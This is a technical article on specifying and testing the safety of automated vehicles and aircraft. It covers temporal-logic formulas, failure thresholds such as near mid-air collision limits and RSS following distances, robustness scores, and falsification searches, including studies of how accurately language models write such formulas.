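Some words are hard to define. In his talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Sanjit Seshia (2021) asks how anyone would specify "a car" for a neural network that recognises cars in images. He advises starting with the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, so that the specification need not mention the network's inputs or outputs. This works well in a simulator, where the true distance is available. On a real road, the recorded distance comes from sensors that may make the same errors as the network.

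### True for the wrong reason

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. One of Fainekos's examples is a requirement that if the car's estimate of its own position is badly off and it fails to detect a visible object, it must not crash within the next five seconds. A car whose sensors work perfectly satisfies this requirement even if it crashes. If the sensors worked in all of a thousand test runs, the pass rate would be 100%, but testers would learn nothing from it about how the car copes with sensor failure. They can avoid this problem by counting the runs in which the condition arose and reporting the pass rate for those runs alone.

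The RSS formula has a similar gap. It applies only when the distance changes from safe to unsafe, so a car that is too close for the whole run still satisfies the formula. A separate requirement that the run start at a safe distance closes the gap.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found a related mistake in formulas written by language models. (Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is an older relative of STL that works with true-or-false events instead of measured quantities.) One requirement permits manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions, $e$ and $h$. A typical model answer was

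$$\Box\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \bigcirc p\big)$$

where $a$ means that the automatic mode is active and $p$ that override is permitted. This covers the cases in which override is allowed and leaves out the prohibition. When $e$ or $h$ holds, the formula is true whether or not the system permits an override. Across six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

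A missing time limit also makes a formula too lenient. "When the driver switches cruise control off, it disengages" might become $\Box(\text{off} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{disengaged})$, which is true even if the system disengages an hour later. In a finite recording, "eventually" usually means "before the recording ends", so the result can depend on when the tester stopped recording. Fainekos writes the same kind of rule with $\Diamond_{[0,\tau]}$, which adds a time limit $\tau$ that someone has to choose.

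Even a limit stated as a number must be converted into the units the formula uses. In an example from Ye and colleagues, half an hour becomes 1,800 seconds, 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres, and 200 knots becomes 102.89 metres per second. A mistake in any of these conversions produces a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

### How often do people and language models get it wrong?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge STL specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to err towards approval, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better,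 but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it.

Language models now write many first drafts of such formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa tested 450 formulas generated from 15 software requirements. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Probably the most worrying error, which they counted 23 times, was a formula that could be true when the system broke the rule.

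Models score lower on harder tests. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 LTL formulas, translated them into English, and asked models to recover the originals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right, and accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. Some formulas were far more complex than anything an engineer would write, with up to nine nested temporal operators. Faulty English also caused some of the errors. When the team reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote the faulty ones, average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points.

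Translating requirements into STL also involves handling units and thresholds. Ye and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 English cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 and the team's own small model each got 53% right. An automatic comparison with reference formulas had scored Claude at only 26% because it counted harmless differences in form as errors, so low scores in this field may understate accuracy.

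Real laws are even harder to translate into formulas. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) gave sections of the Virginia driving code, averaging 273 words, to four formula generators based on language models. All four produced formulas with the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% on a standard benchmark whose sentences average nine words. Their method then finds example runs on which the formulas give different results, has a language model judge those runs against the legal text, and revises the formulas. The resulting formulas met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of 106 laws, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that those formulas are correct.

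Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they can't fix a sentence that has two meanings. Saha and colleagues discuss the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1, and only the person who wrote the instruction can settle that.

A wrong formula can do more harm than having none. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a checking tool given a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. This may help, but it shouldn't be the only check, since participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve bad specifications even in English. (Their task was harder than confirming a translation, so the error rate may not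 carry over.) Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to the specification. A tester can do this with little effort by writing a few runs by hand, including some that should fail, and checking that those do fail.

### True or false, or a number?

Seshia describes the choice between Boolean (true-or-false) and quantitative specifications as a difference between two research communities. He says Boolean specifications are more composable and fit with formal tools, while quantitative ones are more flexible and fit with optimisation.

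"Composable" means that specifications can be combined without further decisions. If a run satisfies "always keep a safe distance" and "reach the goal within 100 seconds", it satisfies the two joined by "and". Combining a separation of 20 m and an arrival time of 90 seconds into one number, however, requires deciding how to weigh metres of separation against seconds of travel time. Specifications joined by "and" may still be impossible to satisfy together, for instance when the only road to the goal is blocked.

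Formal tools, where they apply, are a strong reason to write a requirement as a formula. Given mathematical models of the system and its environment, a model checker looks for either a proof that every run satisfies the formula or a counterexample. Bayat and colleagues' system instead constructs a controller that satisfies the formula by design. In both cases, the guarantee applies to the model, so it is only as good as the match between the model and the real vehicle.

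Numbers can show how badly a system failed or how close it came to failing, which "true" and "false" leave out. A designer who turns a direct hit into a near miss sees no change in a true-or-false result if both still count as collisions, as they can in the head-on aircraft problem. Similarly, if a million runs of a computer search for failures all return "true", the results don't show which run came closest to failing, so the search has nothing to guide it toward a failure. Numbers are also more flexible because nobody has to set a pass mark in advance. In one of Seshia's examples, a pole balanced on a moving cart earns one point for every time step it stays upright, and the designer doesn't have to say how long is enough.

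Some requirements can't be written as STL formulas. Boufaied and colleagues show that plain STL can't express certain oscillations, because the formula would have to refer to a signal's value at an earlier moment. Aviation standards often set a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours, which a single run can't satisfy or violate.

A true-or-false specification seems better for deciding whether a system passes, and a number better for improving the system or searching for its failures. Seshia recommends languages that offer both, such as STL. Each STL predicate requires a function $h$ to be at least zero, so the value of $h$ is still available after the formula has returned "true" or "false". Those values can be used to calculate a margin for the whole formula, called its robustness.

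## Where is the line between safe and unsafe drawn?

To turn a metric into a specification, a tester chooses a failure threshold $\epsilon$ and counts every run below it as a failure:

$$\psi(\tau) \text{ is true if and only if } f(\tau) \geq \epsilon$$

Corso and colleagues define failures this way so that a computer can search for them. The inequality is reversed if higher values of the metric mean more danger, as with required deceleration.

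The 50 m limit in the head-on aircraft encounter was a threshold of this sort. The failure probability of 37.5% depends heavily on it. With the same policy, the same start and the same distribution of miss distances, other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | 46 m | 48 m | 50 m | 52 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 6.25% | 18.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Moving the line by 6 m multiplies the failure probability by ten, although no aircraft flies any differently. A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the threshold came from. (How many failures a regulator will tolerate across all runs is a separate question, which comes later.)

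### The near mid-air collision

Aviation took about 15 years to settle on defining a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues trace the history in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020). In 1968, a US study group treated any separation under 500 feet as hazardous, whatever the direction. In 1979, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) task force added a 100-foot limit for "critical" cases, where only chance had prevented a collision. The current limits come from a 1983 safety study of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). People who knew the early work on TCAS told Weinert's team that aircraft size was one of the main considerations and the rounding of altitude readings was a minor one. Other researchers used 250 feet in 1970 and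 1,000 feet for helicopters in 1985.

*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) gives a different origin, a statistical analysis of the distances pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses in 1968. That may well explain the 500 feet, but it is harder to see how it could explain the 100 feet, since the 1968 group did not separate horizontal from vertical distance.

The limit is a proxy for an actual collision. As Katz and colleagues point out, applying it doesn't require the shapes of the aircraft, so simulators can treat them as points. Weinert and colleagues report that the aviation community has generally assumed at least ten near mid-air collisions for every collision between crewed aircraft. A rough calculation supports this assumption for airliners. Seen head-on, the zone around an aircraft is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high, or 200,000 square feet. Two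 aircraft 120 feet across and 40 feet tall, about the size of a Boeing 737, can touch only if their centres pass within 120 feet sideways and 40 feet vertically, which is an area of 240 × 80 = 19,200 square feet. If every path through the zone is equally likely, about one near mid-air collision in ten is a collision.

For two drones 15 feet across and 3 feet tall, the same calculation gives one in 1,100. The standard limit therefore greatly overstates the danger when small drones meet. It also makes the airspace look fuller than it is, which is the main concern of *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*. For drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet, Weinert and colleagues look for the smallest limits consistent with the historical assumption about how likely a collision is.

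Drones that share the sky with crewed aircraft also have a much larger limit. US right-of-way rules have long required pilots to keep "well clear" of other aircraft without giving a distance, because pilots can judge it by eye. A drone has no pilot on board to do this, so a government research panel worked on numerical criteria. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a drone is no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once: the projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet, the vertical separation is at most 450 feet, and the modified time to collision is at most 35 seconds. A drone can violate this limit without coming near a collision. According to Weinert and colleagues, an aircraft that is well clear will probably not need a collision avoidance manoeuvre.

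Conventional numbers can stay in use after people have forgotten the reasons for them. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, remark that TCAS contained rules "whose justification has been lost". Those rules decide when to alert a pilot, but the justification for a failure threshold could easily be lost too if nobody writes it down.

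### Injury data

When a collision happens, a threshold can separate severe outcomes from mild ones. Under US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, a car fails a frontal crash test if the head injury criterion exceeds 700. Engineers compute this criterion from the acceleration of a crash dummy's head.

For a driving program in simulation, a tester could start from Joksch's rule for two-vehicle collisions. Solving it for delta-v gives the threshold that matches an accepted probability $p$ of a death:

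$$\Delta v_{\max} = 31.74\, p^{1/4}$$

The speed limit is 5.6 m/s if the accepted chance of a death is 0.1%, 10.0 m/s if it is 1%, and 17.8 m/s if it is 10%. The data relate speed to risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. A tenfold change in the accepted risk changes the speed limit by a factor of only 1.8.

A limit of this kind is a poor replacement for "do not collide". It would pass a run with a 9 m/s collision that injured several people, and Joksch's rule doesn't cover pedestrians. Such a limit is more useful for sorting runs that have already failed.

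### A safe distance that depends on speed

Physics can also set a threshold. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules, defines the safe following distance as the smallest gap that prevents a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to. The diagram in Fainekos's talk builds this distance from three movements:

1. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at $a$. It travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
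2. It then brakes at $b_r$ and travels another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at $b_f$ from the start and travels $v_f^2/2b_f$.

The gap must cover the difference:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car in the examples below is never slower than the front car, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped.

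Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During its response time of 1 second, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², so it covers 26 m and reaches 27 m/s before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 91 m to stop. The front car stops after 39 m, so the safe distance is 26 + 91 − 39 = 78 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance is 61 m and the safe distance falls to 48 m.

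| Speed of both cars | Safe distance, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Safe distance, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 23 m | 17 m |
| 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) | 44 m | 29 m |
| 25 m/s | 78 m | 48 m |
| 35 m/s | 131 m | 74 m |

The formula for a safe following distance comes from physics, but the distance it gives depends on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. At 25 m/s, a gap of 60 m is too short if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and longer than necessary if it brakes at 6 m/s². The lower rate requires a gap of 78 m, or 3.1 seconds, a standard that most drivers on a busy motorway would probably fail. The higher rate requires 48 m, or 1.9 seconds, which is close to the two-second rule that many driving instructors teach.

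Under RSS, the assumed braking rate is also an obligation on the rear car. A manufacturer that assumes 6 m/s² has to be confident that the car can brake that hard on a wet road with a full load, so it would be a mistake to choose that rate just because the resulting distance looks more normal.

A regulator can also publish a table of minimum gaps. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane. In its original version, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the minimum time gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The 1.6-second gap at 60 km/h is 26.7 m, a little less than the shorter RSS distance and far less than the longer one.

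A threshold that changes with speed still fits the definition at the start of this section if the metric is the smallest value of "actual gap minus safe distance" during the run and the threshold is zero. This test is stricter than RSS itself, because it fails every run with a negative margin, even when somebody caused it by cutting in front of the car.

### A careful driver as the standard

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper by European Commission researchers, describes Regulation 157 as the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. For cut-ins, the regulation compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the system has to avoid it too. If not, the scenario is "unpreventable" and a collision does not count as a failure.

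The driver is simulated, and an annex to the regulation, published by the UNECE (the UN's economic commission for Europe), contains two versions. The first can brake but not steer. This driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. The driver sees a danger only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

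These figures determine where the line falls. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves into its lane, so the closing speed is 5.6 m/s. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the simulated driver brakes, by 2.9 m while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 m at full braking, so the driver needs about 10 m to avoid a collision. This estimate leaves out the slightly harder braking that the annex allows once the two cars fully overlap. A collision counts as a failure of the system if the other car cuts in 11 m ahead, but is excused if it cuts in 9 m ahead.

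The driver in the second version anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. The formula has the same form as the RSS formula, with a response time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 m/s², hardest braking at 6 m/s², and braking at 7 m/s² for the other car. In the same cut-in, this driver would start to brake gently at a gap of about 42 m, while the first driver would see no danger until 11 m. The second driver has no separate 0.4 seconds for assessing the risk and needs a gap of only 8 to 9 m to avoid the collision. A collision after a cut-in at 9.5 m is therefore a failure under the second model but excused under the first, and the annex allows testers to take guidance from either.

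A human standard also permits collisions that a machine could prevent. A computer that started braking after 0.2 seconds, with the same brakes as the first driver, could avoid a collision after a cut-in at about 5 m. According to the annex, automated systems may be able to prevent some of the "unpreventable" collisions. Matching a careful driver seems a reasonable minimum for approval, but a manufacturer that designed only to meet that minimum would leave much of the computer's speed unused.

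### What the verdict leaves out

Two aircraft at the same altitude that pass 499 feet apart have a near mid-air collision. At 501 feet they do not, and a true-or-false specification classifies them the same way as two aircraft 5,000 feet apart. The two-foot difference may be smaller than the error in the recorded positions, while the difference between 501 and 5,000 feet clearly matters.

The airspace around Reagan National Airport shows how much can depend on the choice of limit. The NTSB's final report on the January 2025 collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), adds a third count to the two mentioned earlier. All three cover approaches between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024.

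| Horizontal separation | Vertical separation | Events | Events per month | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1.6% |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 0.009% |

(The NTSB's own table has 0.004% in the last row, but 85 divided by the 944,179 commercial operations in that period is 0.009%.)

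Under the widest limit, one operation in 62 involved a close approach, so close approaches look like a normal part of flying there. Under the limit in the last row, about one in 11,000 did. The two narrower limits also count different events. A helicopter 500 feet to the side and 300 feet below is counted only among the 210, and one 1,400 feet to the side and 100 feet below only among the 85. Neither count shows how many of these aircraft missed each other by 50 feet.

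None of the three limits is the standard one for a near mid-air collision. Applying the standard limit would have exposed a problem with the route itself. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would be only about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach to runway 33. Both crews could follow the charts exactly and still come within the standard vertical limit of 100 feet.

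A different threshold made the airport look safer than average. Near the airport, TCAS issued instructions to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. However, TCAS suppresses these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, to avoid false alarms near the ground. The aeroplane and the helicopter collided well below that height, where even a very close approach would not have been counted.

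An automatic FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but human reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions. An FAA safety manager told investigators that reviewers could judge the possibility of a collision differently. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, told CBS News that the warnings had "just looked like noise in the data".

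The NTSB has asked the FAA to create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. For this purpose, the exact limit probably matters less than using the same one everywhere, because a fixed limit allows comparisons between airports and over time. FAA officials have reported that close encounters involving helicopters at Las Vegas fell by 30% in the three weeks after they made changes there, although three weeks is too short to show a lasting improvement.

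Applying several limits to the same runs preserves more information than applying one. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a simulation study of air taxis, counts how often aircraft come within 500 m, 150 m and 10 m of each other horizontally. The three counts show whether a design reduces only the 500 m events or also prevents the closest approaches.

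Testers can also record how far and for how long a run crossed the line. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* does this for drones with a "penetration integral", which adds up over time how deep the drone is inside the well clear limits:

$$\text{PI} = \sum_i \min\left(\frac{4000 - \text{HMD}_i}{4000}, \frac{450 - \text{VMD}_i}{450}\right)\frac{35 - \tau_{\text{mod},i}}{35}\,\Delta T$$

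HMD and VMD are the horizontal and vertical miss distances in feet, and $\Delta T$ is the length of a time step in seconds. A drone that spends 3 seconds just inside the limits, with an HMD of 3,600 feet, a VMD of 90 feet and a modified time to collision of 28 seconds, scores 0.06. One that spends 20 seconds with values of 1,000 feet, 90 feet and 7 seconds scores 12. Both drones violate the same specification. The study treats violations that score below 2 as brief and harmless and those that score above 10 as significant, which adds two more thresholds.

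## How is a true-or-false specification turned back into a number?

The penetration integral measures how badly a drone violated the "well clear" limits, but it works only for that specification, and somebody had to design it. Two other methods turn any specification into a number. Testers can count failures to get a failure probability, or they can calculate each run's robustness, which is the margin by which the run passed or failed.

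### Counting failures

Recall that the failure probability is the average score when each failed run scores 1 and every other run scores 0. Mathematicians call this score an indicator, and Corso and colleagues write the average as an expected value:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\psi(\tau) \text{ is false}\}\big]$$

A tester who has a simulator but no table of probabilities can estimate the probability of failure by drawing runs at random from the expected conditions and calculating the fraction that fail. For example, 12 failures in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 1.2%.

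Expected values are easy to combine. If 2% of night drives and 0.5% of day drives fail, and a quarter of drives are at night, the overall failure probability is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%. The indicator also has no units, so a tester can average it for any specification, however complicated the formula.

Like any true-or-false result, the indicator counts a narrow failure the same as a direct hit and gives no guidance to a search for failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, a random search needs 100,000 simulations on average to find the first failure.

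### Keeping the margins

The true-or-false reading of an STL predicate $h \geq 0$ uses only the sign of $h$ and throws its size away. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, show how little has to change to keep it. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "not" is a change of sign, "and" is a minimum, and "or" is a maximum. "Always" is a long "and" over all the moments in its window, so it is a minimum too, and "eventually" is a maximum. Now put the value of $h$ in place of +1 or −1 and leave the other rules alone. The result is the robustness, written $\rho$:

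| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Predicate $h \geq 0$ | The value of $h$ at that moment |
| Not A | $-\rho(A)$ |
| A and B | The smaller of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| A or B | The larger of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| If A, then B | The larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| Always A | The smallest $\rho(A)$ in the window |
| Eventually A | The largest $\rho(A)$ in the window |

("A until B" combines the two kinds of rule. For each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest of these results.)

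For a specification that came from a metric and a threshold, the rules return the metric minus the threshold. "The miss distance is at least 50 m" has a robustness of +1 m on the calm run and −3 m on the gust run. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 in that window and scores about 0.4, while another reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2. In the first run, the car also exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds, but this does not affect the score.

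The rules are more useful when a formula has several predicates. For "no near mid-air collision" they give

$$\rho = \min_t \max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100)$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. Take the aircraft that starts at the same altitude as another and climbs to pass 1,000 feet above it:

| Moment | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
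| 30,000 feet apart, same altitude | 29,500 | −100 | 29,500 |
| 3,000 feet apart, 600 feet higher | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Directly overhead, 1,000 feet higher | −500 | 900 | 900 |

If these are the only recorded moments, the robustness is 900 feet. For the encounter that comes within 450 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the margins at the closest point are −50 and −10 feet, so the robustness is −10 feet. Ten more feet of vertical separation would have brought the aircraft to the limit.

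A user of Ψ-TaLiRo, a free tool for testing simulated systems, can enter a formula such as "always (alt >= 0)" and a recorded trajectory, and a monitoring program calculates the value.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009) that these rules are sound, meaning that a run satisfies the specification if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the run satisfies the specification. "At least 50 m" and "more than 50 m" both have zero robustness at 50 m, although only the first is true there. Donzé and Maler count zero as true. This gives the right answer for a single "at least" predicate but the wrong one for its negation, which also has zero robustness.

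The size of the number also guarantees that any trajectory staying closer than $|\rho|$ to the recorded one at every moment gets the same verdict. Aircraft that pass 499 or 501 feet apart at the same altitude have a robustness of −1 or +1 feet, so if the recorded separation could be wrong by 30 feet, neither verdict is reliable. At 5,000 feet apart, the robustness is 4,500 feet, and a 30-foot error doesn't change the verdict.

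The same guarantee covers gaps in the recording. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous motion if the motion between samples cannot exceed the computed margin and the samples are dense enough for the formula's time windows. In the earlier example of a direct hit recorded as a 150 m miss, a margin above 150 m would be enough for the verdict on an "always stay apart" rule to hold between samples.

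These guarantees depend on what $h$ measures. "The horizontal separation is at least 500 feet" can be written as $d_h - 500 \geq 0$ or as $d_h^2 - 250{,}000 \geq 0$, which are true in exactly the same cases. At 501 feet, the first scores 1 and the second scores 1,001. Both signs are right, but the second score is in square feet and doesn't directly measure how large an error it would take to change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this problem by scoring a predicate with the distance from the current state to the boundary of the region where the predicate is true.

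Even then, the recursive rules give only a lower bound on the true margin. The exact robustness of a passing run is its distance to the nearest trajectory that fails. For a failing run, it is the distance to the nearest trajectory that passes, with a minus sign. Calculating it requires finding every trajectory that satisfies the formula, which is rarely practical. The rules avoid this by measuring the distance to each predicate's boundary separately.

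Suppose two aircraft remain 800 feet apart horizontally and 500 feet vertically. The margins are 300 and 400 feet, so the rule for "or" returns 400. But a near mid-air collision would require the horizontal separation to shrink by 300 feet and the vertical separation by 400. On a plot with the two separations as axes, that is a distance of 500, which is the exact robustness. Fainekos and Pappas give a more extreme example, the formula "$x \geq 0$ or $x \leq 0$". No disturbance could make it false, so its exact robustness is infinite, yet the rules return zero at $x = 0$.

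The two values agree for a passing run if the formula uses only "and" and "always" (with "not" allowed on single predicates), and for a failing run if it uses only "or" and "eventually". In other cases the computed number may be too close to zero. This error is cautious for a passing run, which has at least the margin shown, but it can make a failure look milder than it was.

### Six routes for a delivery robot

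Lindemann and colleagues calculate the robustness of six routes for their delivery robot, which must visit region A and then region B while staying out of C and D. All four regions are fixed. A and C are squares with sides of 1 unit, and B and D are discs with a radius of 0.7.

| Route | Robustness | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | The robot cuts through D and fails. Moving the route by less than 0.15 would not rescue it. |
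| 2 | 0.01 | The robot passes, but only just avoids D. The pass is guaranteed only against shifts smaller than 0.01. |
| 3 to 6 | 0.25 each | The robot stays well away from D. It still passes if its position shifts by anything less than 0.25 at every moment. |

A true-or-false check puts route 2 in the same class as routes 3 to 6. If the position sensor can be wrong by 0.05, treating route 2 as a possible failure would be more sensible.

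The four equal scores are harder to interpret than they look. Since the routes differ, the limiting factor is probably something they share, such as how far they enter a target region, and not their distance from the obstacles. Region A is only 1 unit wide, so no route can be more than 0.5 inside it. "Eventually in A" therefore caps the robustness of the whole formula at 0.5, even for a robot that never comes near an obstacle. A tester who wants to know about clearance from obstacles should calculate the robustness of that part of the formula separately. (If the positions of the obstacles are uncertain, a single route no longer has a single score.)

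### Searching for failures with robustness

A computer search called falsification uses robustness to choose which runs to simulate. It picks the inputs or disturbances for a run, simulates the run and calculates its robustness. It then uses the results so far to choose inputs that might give a lower robustness, and stops when the robustness is negative.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared a random search with the best tools from a 2025 competition and with their own method, in which a language model (GPT-5 mini) proposes the inputs. In the case of the car that must not exceed 120, an input consists of ten numbers: the throttle position at seven times and the brake at three. The prompt to the model includes the formula, the names of the signals, and the last ten attempts with their robustness. They tested 21 specifications, with ten searches for each. Here are five of them, with the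 average number of simulations in the searches that found a failure:

| Specification | Random | Best 2025 tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | None found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Car: speed limit under a condition on engine speed | 251.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Car: a rule about gear changes | 923.0 (1 search in 10) | 8.7 | None found |
| A line of cars following each other | 28.5 | 31.4 | 17.1 |
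| Magnet under a neural network controller | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 search in 10) |

The language model came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications. It could run only 100 simulations per search, while the competition allowed 1,500, so its failures on the gear rule may be due more to the smaller budget than to the method.

The results for the competition tools are fairly good evidence that robustness helps. FReaK, which won on most specifications, learns a simplified model of the system from its simulations and then calculates which inputs should give the lowest robustness. On the second row, it needed about a fortieth as many simulations as random search. But random search slightly beat the best tool on the line of cars.

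The language model's results are weaker evidence because, on six specifications, it found a failure with its first simulation in every search, before it had received any robustness value. Full throttle is an obvious first guess when the goal is to break a speed limit and an input is called "throttle". Those successes came from the signal names, which a purely numerical search can't use.

### When one margin hides another

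Robustness compares margins that may have little to do with each other. In the near mid-air collision formula, the "or" takes the larger of a horizontal and a vertical margin, as if a foot in one direction were worth a foot in the other. Consider two moments, neither of which is a near mid-air collision:

| Separation | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Score in feet | Score with each margin divided by its limit |
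|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet horizontal, 160 feet vertical | −200 | 60 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 700 feet horizontal, 20 feet vertical | 200 | −80 | 200 | 0.4 |

In feet, the second moment looks more than three times as safe as the first. Dividing the horizontal margins by 500 and the vertical ones by 100 makes the first look safer. Both scores stay positive, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the scaling preserves soundness. But it changes the ranking of the two moments, and a search follows that ranking.

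Which ranking is better depends on how fast the margins can disappear. Two aircraft closing at 240 knots lose 200 feet of horizontal separation in half a second. If one climbs or descends towards the other at 1,500 feet per minute, 60 feet of vertical separation lasts 2.4 seconds. The second moment is more dangerous in that encounter, as the divided scores suggest, but it might not be for two helicopters drifting slowly sideways.

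The problem is worse when the units differ. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, use the rule "whenever the engine runs above 4,000 rpm, the speed is above 20". Its robustness at each moment is the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$. The engine margin can be in the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, so for most of a run the speed doesn't affect the robustness.

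Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a change of units can harm a search. One of their specifications for a simulated car requires the speed to stay below a limit and the engine to stay below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. They multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which changes nothing about the car or about which runs fail. Then they ran 30 searches with Breach, an established falsification tool, for each of five speed limits:

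| Speed multiplied by | Successful searches out of 30, speed limit 135 | Average over five speed limits | Average for Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

This shows more clearly than the comparison with random search that robustness guides a search, because only the scores changed. It also shows that robustness can guide a search the wrong way. Multiplying the speed by 10 brings the two signals to a similar size, which an engineer would probably do to fix the problem, but it nearly eliminated the successes. The search kept trying to push the engine above 4,780 rpm, which this car cannot do. With a factor of 0.01, the speed margin was nearly always the smaller one, so taking the minimum directed the search toward the speed, the only part of the formula that could fail.

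A good scale therefore depends on which part of the formula can fail, and a tester usually doesn't know that before the search. More basically, normalising requires the range of each variable, which Corso and colleagues note may not be known in advance. The method in the last column avoids combining the margins. It tries both halves of the formula and puts more attempts into the half where the search is reducing robustness by a larger proportion. It works almost equally well in any unit, but only for formulas with two halves.

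### When one moment decides everything

A minimum over time depends only on the worst moment, which is the weakness described earlier for the minimum gap. For "always stay at least 10 m behind the car ahead", the run with the one-second cut-in scores −8 m and the run with eight seconds of tailgating scores −2 m.

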